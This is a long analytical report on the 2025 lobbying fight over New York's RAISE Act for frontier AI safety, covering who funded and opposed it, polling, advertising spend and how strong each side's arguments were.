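| Democrats 87% | Black voters 97% | New York City 87% |
| Republicans 82% | White voters 90% | Suburbs 82% |
| Unaffiliated 71% | Hispanic voters 79% | Upstate 83% |

Shelter didn't say who had commissioned the poll. Empire Report marked his article as sponsored content, which normally means somebody paid for the space, but neither the site nor Shelter named the payer. He wrote it as advice to legislators, many of whom would have known his name because he had worked for years with the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democratic majority. He told them that voters would reward them for backing the bill, with 64 percent more likely to support a candidate who backed it and 4 percent less likely. He also encouraged Hochul, putting her approval rating at 54 percent. All this suggests a poll made for lobbying. Advocacy groups often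 commission such polls, and the results can be accurate, but readers need to see the question to judge them.

Shelter didn't print the wording of the poll question. His article describes the bill as requiring companies to test for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid or automated crime, before releasing their products, and to adopt reasonable safeguards if they find serious threats. If the interviewers used a similar description, the high support isn't surprising. Few voters can have heard of the bill in May 2025, so most must have been reacting to the description. Shelter also didn't say whether they heard an argument against the bill, which would matter a great deal.

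The poll can't have tested the version of the bill that passed, because the interviews ended on May 20 and the sponsors printed that version on June 9, the day the article appeared. At the time of the interviews, the bill still had its annual audits and whistleblower protections. One of the form letters to Hochul claimed 84 percent support only for "the bill's goals". Transformer wrote that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the legislation itself, and this stronger claim is the one that spread.

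The figures for support by race and ethnicity are also puzzling. They show support from 97 percent of Black voters, 90 percent of white voters and 79 percent of Hispanic voters, but only 84 percent of voters overall. The overall figure could be that low only if Hispanic voters made up more than half of the three groups, or if support was much lower among everyone else. Hispanic voters are nowhere near half of New York's electorate. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a misprint or very low support in a small remaining group, but Shelter gave none.

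Even so, the poll is reasonable evidence that New Yorkers of both parties liked the idea of safety rules for the most powerful AI. An error in the subgroups or a friendly question is unlikely to have turned a minority into 84 percent. New Yorkers were also wary of AI in general. A separate poll, Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*, found that they judged its disadvantages too great by 43 percent to 37. But by December the argument was over which safety rules New York should have, and the Beacon poll didn't measure that. A voter who had heard Shelter's description in May might have been just as happy with Hochul's version.

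### Who paid for the campaign

Much less is known about the supporters' spending than about their opponents'. Organizations that lobby New York State must report their spending to its Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government, and journalists used these filings to track the industry's lobbying. Transformer found more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts for one opposing group. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Journalists have written far less about the supporters' filings, and there is no reliable public total for what the supporters spent in Albany.

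Part of the difficulty is that Encode AI Corporation is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may lobby without limit and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, a page compiled from federal lobbying records, shows that the group hired an outside firm, HillNorth, and that its most recent filing listed no spending. Those records don't cover lobbying of New York's government.

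Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The registration alone doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed the bill, so it isn't enough to count Anthropic's spending toward either side.

The visible parts of the campaign were mostly cheap. A letter, a web form and a press release cost very little, and volunteers wrote at least some of the appeals. The poll and the newspaper advertisement would have cost more. When Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. The supporters probably spent a good deal less than their opponents, but this is a guess because one side's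 accounts are largely missing. The comparison also leaves out indirect help, such as the fundraiser Bores held for Hochul in October.

### Why child-safety groups joined

The June bill addressed catastrophes with at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the parents who wrote to Hochul were thinking of chatbots that talk to individual unhappy teenagers.

They still believed the bill would help. Their letter gave three examples of catastrophic failures that would oblige a company to hold back a model. Two of them, assistance with bioweapons and evasion of safety checks, were at least the kind of danger the bill was written for. The third was a model "that encourages self-harm in minors". Here they misread the bill in all but the most extreme case, because the release ban would have applied only if the model's conduct would have been a serious crime if a person did it and risked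 death or serious injury on the scale of 100 people.

The industry-backed American Innovators Network published *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, a page urging New Yorkers to demand a veto. The group wrote that the law would have "little impact on the safety of kids or consumers". Going by the bill's text, this was more accurate about children than the parents' letter.

The alliance still made sense for both sides. As the parents pointed out, the companies that build the most powerful models also build the chatbots that teenagers use, often with the same technology. Both camps also objected that companies learn about dangers in private and say nothing. Bores had made this point about tobacco and oil companies, and the parents made it about social media. A law that forced developers to publish their safety plans and report their worst failures wouldn't have protected a particular child, but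 it would have established that the state can demand such information. That may have been reason enough to support the bill for people who had watched social media companies avoid regulation for a decade.

Both sides also had tactical reasons to work together. Engineered pandemics seem remote to most voters, and a parent who has lost a child is a far more persuasive advocate than a policy analyst. These families already trusted Gounardes because he had sponsored the state's laws on children and social media. The child-safety groups got a bill that had passed both chambers by huge margins and needed only a signature. Encode's own account of AI's dangers had already put "enable bioweapons" next to "hurt children".

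In 2026 Bores sponsored a separate bill to address the parents' concerns. It forbids chatbot operators to offer "unsafe features" to minors and lets the attorney general enforce the ban. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the Assembly passed it unanimously, after Bores told colleagues that they could no longer look parents in the eye and claim to be taking their children's safety seriously. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) called it the strongest set of youth AI protections in the country and said more than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners had endorsed it. Lewis (2026) reported in *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* that by early November the governor had signed legislation limiting the chatbot features available to children.

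Encode, meanwhile, has returned to campaigning on catastrophic risk. At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a stricter successor, the RAISE Act 2.0. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) quotes Ben Snyder, Encode's director of state policy, in support of the bill. Snyder particularly stressed its independent, state-licensed examiners, who would check companies' own safety claims. The sponsors had removed a simpler version of this idea, outside audits, from the original bill in June 2025.

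## Who opposed the bill, and how did they lobby against it?

Investors, trade associations and free-market think tanks led the opposition to the RAISE Act, while most of the companies it would regulate let these groups speak for them. Some opponents asked Governor Hochul for a veto, others wanted a narrower law, and at least one group asked for changes first and a veto later. According to San Francisco Public Press, 73 of the 79 letters submitted to legislators backed the bill. But a single letter against it could carry the names of eight organizations, and the opponents also paid for lobbyists, advertisements and mass text messages.

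### Trade associations and think tanks

On May 12, 2025, a month before the vote, eight organizations sent a joint letter to the leaders of both parties in the Legislature, as Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that day. Five were trade associations for technology companies: the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance, the Software & Information Industry Association, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The other three were Engine, which represents startups, and R Street and TechFreedom, think tanks that generally favor light regulation. Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed as an individual.

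R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* opposed the bill outright and proposed no edits to it. The signers wanted New York to target specific misuses of AI and enforce existing laws instead of regulating the models themselves. They also singled out the annual independent audits as a barrier to new companies.

The Consumer Technology Association, which runs the CES trade show, objected to the audits too, because it thought there weren't yet enough qualified auditors. Its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) is dated June 9, the day the sponsors printed a version of the bill without audits, so one of the memo's three main objections was out of date almost immediately.

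Dropping the audits doesn't seem to have won over any of these groups. On June 17, five days after the bill passed, CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto it. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, did the same that day in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), arguing, among other things, that forcing companies to describe the risks of their products raised First Amendment concerns. Smaller fines or a higher threshold wouldn't have answered that objection. The Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto, telling Hochul that the bill had no "clear policy rationale", according to Transformer.

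Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported in late June that, besides the RAISE Act, the industry was lobbying against a health data bill and a bill requiring warnings on social media platforms with "addictive" features. In November, NetChoice and a newer group, the American Innovators Network, were still pressing Hochul to reject the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

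In a statement after the session, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, called the bill well-intentioned but said it "misses the mark", and offered to keep working with policymakers. It didn't ask for a veto in that statement, but National Law Review reported that the group, whose members include Google and Meta, had strongly urged one.

By December, Tech:NYC was discussing the wording of the bill with lawmakers. Transformer reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to that of California's SB 53, and that the governor's draft made bigger changes than the group had sought. When Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC praised her for largely aligning it with California's law, which would make the rules clearer for companies that operate in both states.

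### Two kinds of investors

The New York venture capitalists who wrote to legislative leaders on May 29 made a more limited request than the trade associations. They asked the Legislature to reconsider the bill's "auditing and liability provisions" and offered to help write something better. Empire Report lists 31 signatures, ten of them from Union Square Ventures, a New York firm. The other signers included the two chief executives of the eyeglass company Warby Parker and Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who later helped raise money for Hochul.

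Eleven days after this letter, the sponsors removed the audit provision. Three groups of opponents had attacked it within a month, which makes it more plausible that the removal was a concession to industry. The liability provisions stayed in the bill, so the investors got at most half of what they had asked for.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two California investment firms, didn't sign the letter but were involved in the broader campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest venture capital firms in the United States, and Y Combinator is best known for funding very young startups. On June 13, the day after the bill passed, Bores wrote on X that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling legislators to rally opposition, according to National Law Review. *The Precautionary Empire*, the firm's essay on technology regulation, grouped the RAISE Act with a California bill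 as "burdensome" and likely to create barriers for AI developers.

By August, the two firms were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Their push for a veto fits Bores's complaint that the California investors wouldn't suggest edits to his drafts. He told Transformer that groups that had lost the debate on substance wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

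Startup investors fought hard against the bill, although Bores thought it would cover about ten companies. One possible reason is that the June bill defined a large developer by its spending on computing, not its revenue. Transformer pointed out that it could therefore have covered a company such as Safe Superintelligence, a startup that was thought to be training large models while earning nothing. Venture capital firms fund such companies. Many of their other startups build products on open models that larger developers release for free, and several opponents argued that the bill would discourage these releases.

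The pressure continued after a veto became unlikely. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the chapter amendment. He said Andreessen Horowitz and the industry groups worked together to disparage the bill.

### The American Innovators Network

The American Innovators Network, which launched on April 2, 2025, four weeks after Bores introduced his bill, ran much of the public campaign. Its founding partners were Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the technology companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Its executive director, Vanessa Day, had been a senior adviser to the Republican politician Paul Ryan and a vice president at the political consulting firm Targeted Victory, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025).

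The American Innovators Network said it would represent "Little Tech", meaning startups and entrepreneurs, against the industry's giants. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said at the launch that "six or so huge companies" shouldn't dictate policy. The RAISE Act was an awkward target for such a group because it regulated roughly those companies and almost no startups. The network replied that the bill added up computing costs over a company's whole life, so that "every startup will eventually be covered", though that could be true only of startups that go on to train frontier models.

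The American Innovators Network named few startups as partners during the fight over the bill. *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, from its 2025 campaign for a federal pause on state AI laws, listed only one new partner, Scale AI. By April 2026 the network listed 31 partners, but one of them was Speedrun, Andreessen Horowitz's own startup program. How much each partner paid isn't public.

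At first, the network asked legislators to revise the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, saying in a June memo that it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications." It planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. In the memo, the network also warned of scenarios such as educators and domestic violence counselors facing legal trouble for using AI. The RAISE Act couldn't have caused this, because it placed no duties on people who only used AI. The scenarios may have concerned the other two bills, but a legislator skimming the memo could easily have missed that.

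The sponsors also criticised their opponents harshly. Bores told the reporter that nobody should take advice from Andreessen Horowitz because it had hired Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted over a man's death on the New York subway. The hiring had nothing to do with the bill. Gounardes said that the biggest voices in technology were the people who had "bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign". That was more relevant to Democratic colleagues, but it didn't address the memo.

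The American Innovators Network also ran a petition, *Stop the RAISE Act*, that asked New Yorkers to oppose the same three bills. Signers who gave a phone number and ticked a box agreed to receive automated calls and texts, so the network could contact them later. After the RAISE Act passed, the network stopped mentioning revisions and asked for a veto.

### Contracts, advertisements and text messages

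Transformer found state records showing that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One was with J Strategies, which planned "hyperlocal activation services", meaning it would recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and use social media, online petitions and community outreach for what the contract called "grassroots mobilization".

San Francisco Public Press called this an astroturf campaign, a paid effort that imitates spontaneous public support. It attributed the campaign to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed Bores's run for Congress, but the phrase it quoted matches the network's contract with J Strategies. The confusion is understandable because Andreessen Horowitz backed both groups. The label seems fair for the plan, but perhaps not for everyone who took part. Some New Yorkers who signed the petition may have sincerely disliked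 the bill, and the bill's supporters also used form letters. The network also disclosed on the petition that it had paid for the effort.

Besides the lobbying contracts, the network spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills between the start of June and early October. Transformer's review of advertising records found almost $60,000 in Google ads against the RAISE Act, which users had seen more than 6 million times since late June. The network had also spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads, with about 2 million views from the start of June to early August. Some of these ads linked to a form letter to the governor. Other ads ran on X, which doesn't publish what advertisers spend.

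The contracts and the advertisements add up to about $370,000 or more. Transformer gave a more cautious total of at least $300,000, perhaps because some of the contract money might have paid for advertising. A contract's value is also closer to a maximum than a record of what was spent, since either side can end the contract early.

The text messages came later, and their cost is harder to estimate. The American Prospect reported in December that the network had been sending New Yorkers "text blasts" against the bill. Gounardes joked to San Francisco Public Press that, by these accounts, the RAISE Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". The same article dates the $100,000 in digital advertising to the weeks before Hochul's December deadline. Transformer had already reported that sum in October, so the network must have spent it earlier, and its total for the year may well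 have been higher.

### The AI Alliance and its universities

The AI Alliance promotes open AI development, in which developers publish their models for others to download and modify. On June 10, two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025) told legislative leaders that the bill's duties were "unworkable" and would amount to a ban on releasing large open models in New York. It said the bill wasn't ready to move forward and offered to work with lawmakers on another approach. It had also lobbied against California's SB 1047 and President Biden's executive order on AI.

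On November 23, while Hochul was considering the bill, the Alliance began running ads on Meta's platforms titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". The ads warned that the bill would slow a technology sector supporting 400,000 jobs. Field (2025) estimated in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, using Meta's public advertising library, that the campaign had cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and might have reached more than two million people.

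The Alliance's members include Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and Hugging Face. They also include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State and Notre Dame, along with the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. Field, a reporter at The Verge, asked these institutions whether they knew they had become part of an advertising campaign against an AI safety bill. Only Northeastern replied, and it hadn't provided a comment by publication.

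This silence doesn't show that the universities supported the ads, or even knew about them. Field described their involvement as inadvertent, a more cautious description than "part of the push" in the article's headline. The Alliance signed its June letter only in its own name, and Field didn't report which members had approved or paid for the ads.

Field also described several universities' links to AI companies. Anthropic had given 50,000 people at Northeastern access to its Claude models, for example, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sat on OpenAI's board. Field didn't name Anthropic or OpenAI as members of the Alliance, so these links do little to explain the Alliance's opposition to the bill, though they raise reasonable questions about academic independence. The universities' membership still mattered because it let the Alliance tell legislators that it represented "academic experts"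 as well as companies.

### What the advertising figures can show

Dividing the cost of each campaign by its audience gives these rough prices:

| Campaign | Spending | Audience | Cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators Network, Google | Almost $60,000 | 6 million views | About $10 |
| Innovators Network, Facebook | $57,000 to $70,000 | 2 million views | About $29 to $35 |
| AI Alliance, Meta platforms | $17,000 to $25,000 | Perhaps 2 million people | About $8.50 to $12.50 |

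The first two rows count views, which can include the same person many times, while the third counts people. If some of those people saw the Alliance's ads more than once, the Alliance paid even less per view than the table suggests, perhaps less than a third of what the network paid on Facebook.

The prices are a poor measure of how persuasive the ads were. A video usually costs more than a still image, and a narrow audience, such as politically active people in a few districts, costs more than a broad one. The network's Facebook ads may have been expensive because they were carefully targeted or just because they were badly bought. A view also doesn't mean that anyone read the ad.

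The network's 8 million recorded views amount to fewer than one for every two New Yorkers. Advertising systems often show an ad to the same people repeatedly, so the number who saw one was probably much smaller. Neither the network nor Hochul's office has published how many people sent the form letter or whether the governor's staff took any notice.

The ads might also have influenced Hochul without changing many voters' minds. She was preparing to run for reelection in 2026, and a visible campaign would have reminded her that the bill had opponents with money. This is plausible, but the advertising records are equally consistent with the money having been wasted.

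### Alphabet, Meta and the state filings

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lobbied on bills like the RAISE Act both directly and through trade associations. Bloomberg Government found in state filings that several big technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023.

It is hard to estimate spending on a single bill from these filings. A company can hire a lobbyist to work on AI, children's privacy and health data, and report one payment alongside a list of bills. Attributing the whole payment to the RAISE Act would greatly exaggerate the spending on it, but counting none of it would be just as wrong. The filings also don't reliably show what a company wanted, since a lobbyist seeking a veto and one seeking a small change to a definition can list the same bill number.

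Reporters have traced roughly $400,000 in spending to the Innovators Network and the AI Alliance, some of it on other bills. For comparison, the delivery company Instacart spent $2 million on lobbying in 2025 and ranked ninth on City & State's list of top spenders (2026). Bores and Gounardes said their opponents had spent millions. This could be right if the figure includes the big companies' lobbying and the super PAC's attacks on Bores, but the public record for the bill alone doesn't establish it.

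Lobbying through associations makes it hard to tell what individual companies thought of the bill. Google and Meta belonged to Tech:NYC, which eventually negotiated for better terms. Meta also belonged to the AI Alliance, which was running ads against the bill at the same time.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic never joined the campaign for a veto, but on June 13, the day after the Legislature voted, co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill in a post on X about the company's concerns. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Anthropic hadn't reached an official position. The company had given the sponsors feedback, and Clark acknowledged that the bill had improved.

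Clark thought that some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply. He said that the definition of a safety incident and the 72-hour deadline could together produce a flood of unnecessary reports and distract from the serious ones. He also said that a company might have no chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state took action. He warned of multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

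Bores replied publicly that much of this was misleading or inflammatory. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing, and that talk of smaller companies repeated a falsehood that "an army of lobbyists" was spreading. Courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He added that financial companies already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and that the first report could be short. He thought a chance to correct mistakes before enforcement would leave the law with almost no force, because only the attorney general could bring a case.

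Bores had the better argument about fines and small companies. The June bill tied fines to the severity of a violation, and a company that has spent $100 million training frontier models is not small, even if Google is much larger. Clark's point about safety incidents was stronger. In the podcast interview before the vote, Bores had to explain which minor failures a developer would have to report. A company lawyer with 72 hours to decide might well report everything to be safe.

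Clark's complaints were consistent with Anthropic's position in Washington. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Republican proposal to block state AI laws too blunt, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency until a national standard could replace them. California's SB 53 came closer to this than the June version of the RAISE Act did, and Anthropic endorsed it. The company had spent $200,000 lobbying to influence SB 53, according to California records reported by San Francisco Public Press, so when it registered as a lobbyist in New York in July, it may also have been trying to shape a bill it could support.

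OpenAI's position was initially further from the sponsors'. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI seems to have said little in public about the June bill.

Both companies welcomed the law when Hochul signed it in December. They told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still preferred a single national standard but called the combination of the New York and California laws "a big step in the right direction". By then Hochul had secured agreement to rewrite the bill. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that she had proposed scaling it back after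 industry lobbying. The agreed version had much lower fines and a narrower definition of the incidents companies must report, which dealt with two of Clark's complaints.

The companies' praise in December is therefore weak evidence that they would have accepted the June bill. OpenAI praised the law while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, which was campaigning against the legislator who wrote it.

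Anthropic has since come to support stricter rules. In 2026 WIRED described the company as a supporter of the first wave of state AI safety laws, including New York's. That description is accurate for December 2025 but leaves out Clark's criticism that June. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, told the magazine that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems, and that the company was now asking states for tougher laws.

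## How strong were the arguments for and against the bill?

Opponents and supporters were often arguing about different texts. The fullest case against the bill, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), went to legislative leaders on May 12, when the March text was current. R Street's coalition objected to the outside audits and to fines tied to a company's spending on computing, but the sponsors had dropped both by the time of the vote. Some of the coalition's claims were wrong even about the March text. It warned that the state might have to approve a model before release, but the bill contained no approval step. It also said fines depended on headcount, but the New York State Senate's March text counted only the employees a developer had retaliated against.

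### Did New York need a law?

The sponsors' main argument was that competition pushes AI companies to cut safety testing. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores described a hypothetical Company A that spends six months on safety tests while Company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so it cuts its own tests to three months, then two, then one. Bores wrote that labs were already shortening their evaluations, and that New York had solved the same problem in cybersecurity, where companies must protect consumer data with reasonable measures and the attorney general can sue those that don't.

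The logic of the race argument is sound, but the June bill set no minimum amount of testing. Each developer wrote its own plan, so Company B could have written three months of testing into its plan and followed it. Only two general standards in the bill could have prevented this, so the strength of the race argument depended on them. The plan had to "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", and the developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

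R Street's coalition said any sweeping regulation should have a clear goal, a rationale and a case that its benefits would exceed its costs, and that the bill lacked all three. That was unfair on the goal and the rationale, since the bill defined the harm it aimed to prevent and the sponsors explained their reasoning at length. But nobody had shown that the benefits would exceed the costs.

The sponsors' evidence was mostly about the danger of AI models. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Bores and Gounardes cited a finding that evaluators rated one model's plans for biological weapons above those of experts with doctorates 72 percent of the time. Bores later added that students without science backgrounds had used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't show that a published safety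 plan would make anyone safer. In 2025 that benefit was a forecast, and there was no comparable American law to test it against.

The evidence on costs was thin too. In the Assembly debate, Bores cited an estimate of one full-time employee from City Journal's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The estimate came from asking leading AI models to read an earlier version of the bill, which still included the audits, and estimate the work involved. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $300 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $840,000, less than 1 percent of the $100 million a company had to spend before the bill applied. But this doesn't include the cost of delaying a release, which was one of the coalition's main concerns.

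The same article argued that the bill focused too much on models, when developers increasingly rely on outside filters, human oversight and monitoring to prevent misuse. This is a weak objection to the text, because the bill called for "technical and organizational protocols" and a developer could have included all three measures in its plan.

The American Innovators Network claimed both that the bill duplicated safeguards many developers already had and that it would crush startups. If a company already does what a law requires, complying shouldn't cost it much. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it also pointed out that leading labs already followed such practices, but saw this as a reason to hold all of them to the same standard. But such a law would add little as long as the labs kept following these practices voluntarily.

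### Would the bill have burdened startups?

The American Innovators Network claimed that the bill would eventually cover every startup, but this assumed that the $100 million threshold included all of a company's research. Costs did add up over time, but the New York State Senate's text of the June bill counted only the computing for frontier models' final training runs, at average published cloud prices. It excluded salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

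A frontier model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so any company that had trained one was already over the total. The running total could make a difference only to companies that distilled frontier models into smaller ones. Some invented examples show how the definitions would have worked:

| Hypothetical company | Large developer under the June bill? |
|---|---|
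| Trains one model with more than 10^26 operations for $120 million | Yes |
| Trains the same model for $90 million | No |
| Trains fifty models below 10^26 operations for $150 million in total | No |
| Distills a frontier model once, for $6 million | No |
| Distills frontier models twenty times, for $6 million each | Yes |
| Builds a product on another company's model | No |

The $90 million case is a real gap in the bill. A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a supporter's clause-by-clause analysis, suggested that the gap would get easier to exploit as hardware became cheaper. The American Innovators Network had argued that more efficient training would bring more startups under the law, but for a model of any given size, it would have made the law less likely to apply.

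The same analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress calling the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The coalition letter that the Chamber signed in May put the number at more than 2,000. According to the analysis, none of the 9,000 would have had to do anything. That is nearly right, but the bill would have applied to a few very well-funded startups that train frontier models before they have any revenue.

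The sponsors exaggerated too. In their May op-ed, they wrote that the bill put no burden on any startup and applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The bill's threshold was $100 million in total, not per year. The March version also required a company below the threshold to publish a basic safety plan before starting a training run that would push it above the threshold. The June version dropped that requirement.

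Opponents also predicted that regulation would entrench the biggest companies. This often happens when every company has to pay the same fixed cost, but under the June bill only the biggest had to pay it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced a similar charge in August 2026 and answered that his company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but this fairly describes how the June bill distributed its direct costs.

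### Could developers of open models have complied?

The better argument about startups was that the bill would hurt them indirectly. The AI Alliance warned that developers would stop releasing large open models, which many startups use for free. It said the bill required developers to predict "an indefinite range of downstream uses" and made them liable for harm they couldn't prevent.

The June bill required developers to test for misuse and modification only in relation to critical harm, so they didn't have to predict ordinary scams or bad medical advice. Its security duties covered only models "within the large developer's control", so a developer didn't have to protect a copy on a stranger's computer.

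The bill also limited when a harm caused by someone else counted as the result of the developer's activities. Those activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and a different design, better security or better safety measures had to be a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. The March text had required only that the developer make the harm substantially easier or more likely. The AI Alliance called the new test "untested", which was true for AI, but courts have long used foreseeability to decide negligence cases.

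R Street's coalition compared the bill to making a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. But the bill didn't make developers compensate victims. The attorney general could seek fines for violations of the bill's duties, and the developer could argue that someone else was to blame. Victims could still sue for negligence under other laws and might have cited a violation of the bill as evidence, so the bill could have increased a developer's liability somewhat.

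The AI Alliance was right that the bill would have been harder on open developers than on their competitors. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or add a filter. It can't do any of this for other people's copies once it has published the weights, and Government Technology notes that people can remove some models' safeguards easily and cheaply. Since the bill required "appropriate safeguards", the same model might have been legal to offer as a service and illegal to release openly. Supporters could reasonably reply that this is the right outcome for a model that could help someone kill a hundred people. Whether the bill would have amounted to a ban on large open models depends on how many of them turn out to be that dangerous, which people could only predict in 2025.

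The AI Alliance also weakened its own case. It called the computing threshold arbitrary because efficient, smaller models were already competing with the largest ones, but it warned that New York companies would be left with "subpar, outdated models". If the first claim was right, startups that lost access to the large open models wouldn't have lost very much.

### Was "unreasonable risk" too vague?

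Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the legislature gave no examples, metrics or probabilities to show which risks were unreasonable, and left the decision to the attorney general. The bill did leave "unreasonable" undefined, but the attorney general could only bring a case, which a court would have decided. The bill also gave no agency the power to write rules on the question. The article gets other parts of the bill wrong. It describes a yearly independent review that the sponsors had removed, and puts the casualty threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100.

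Bores had defended the wording as an ordinary legal standard, and even City Journal's critical article calls "unreasonably" risky a legal term of art. His comparison with cybersecurity supports this defense, because New York's data security law also requires "reasonable" measures. But the comparison is limited, because data breaches are common enough that companies and courts have had many chances to work out which precautions are reasonable, and they have no such experience with AI catastrophes.

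Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. For example, a delay that cost a model's developer $20 million would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of $1 billion in damage by more than 2 percentage points. But expert witnesses could disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between their estimates.

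If a company's safety plan said that a certain test result meant it should stop, and the company got that result and released the model anyway, the attorney general would have had a strong case. Cases against developers who had sincerely believed their models were safe would have been harder. The sponsors could have answered much of the criticism by limiting the ban to risks that a developer knew or should have known about.

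The ban may also have mattered less than either side assumed. A separate clause already required developers to adopt appropriate safeguards "to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", so the ban added most where no available safeguard was good enough. The ban also applied to a company's internal use of a model, though *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a supporter's line-by-line reading of the bill, mistakenly describes deployment as external only.

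The ban didn't survive the governor's amendments, so no court is likely to interpret it. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. A year earlier, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had criticized the bill's unclear definitions. Anthropic's proposal also requires independent testing, which would give the government better evidence than the June 2025 bill offered. The proposal is evidence against the idea that no serious developer could accept legal limits on releases, though it doesn't show that Bores's wording was clear enough.

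### Why exempt universities and Empire AI?

R Street's coalition said that the bill exempted Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York's universities shared computing power for AI research. The coalition asked why any models should be exempt if they were inherently dangerous.

Neither the March text nor the June bill mentioned Empire AI. Both exempted accredited colleges and universities for academic research, but it isn't obvious that a consortium of them would have qualified. The final law does name Empire AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so the coalition's claim became accurate about ten months after it was made. SB 53, by contrast, has no exemption for academic institutions.

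The practical argument for exempting universities was that they couldn't afford to train a frontier model. Empire AI's newest machine cost $40 million, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026), and the University at Albany's *Empire AI Beta* lists 288 of Nvidia's B200 processors. If each processor sustained a million billion operations a second, a roughly realistic rate for training, the machine would need about eleven years to perform 10^26 operations.

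This makes the exemption harmless for now but unnecessary, because the thresholds already excluded such a machine. It could matter later. UBNow reports that the new system has eleven times the training capacity of the one launched in 2024, and another increase of that size would cut the eleven years to one.

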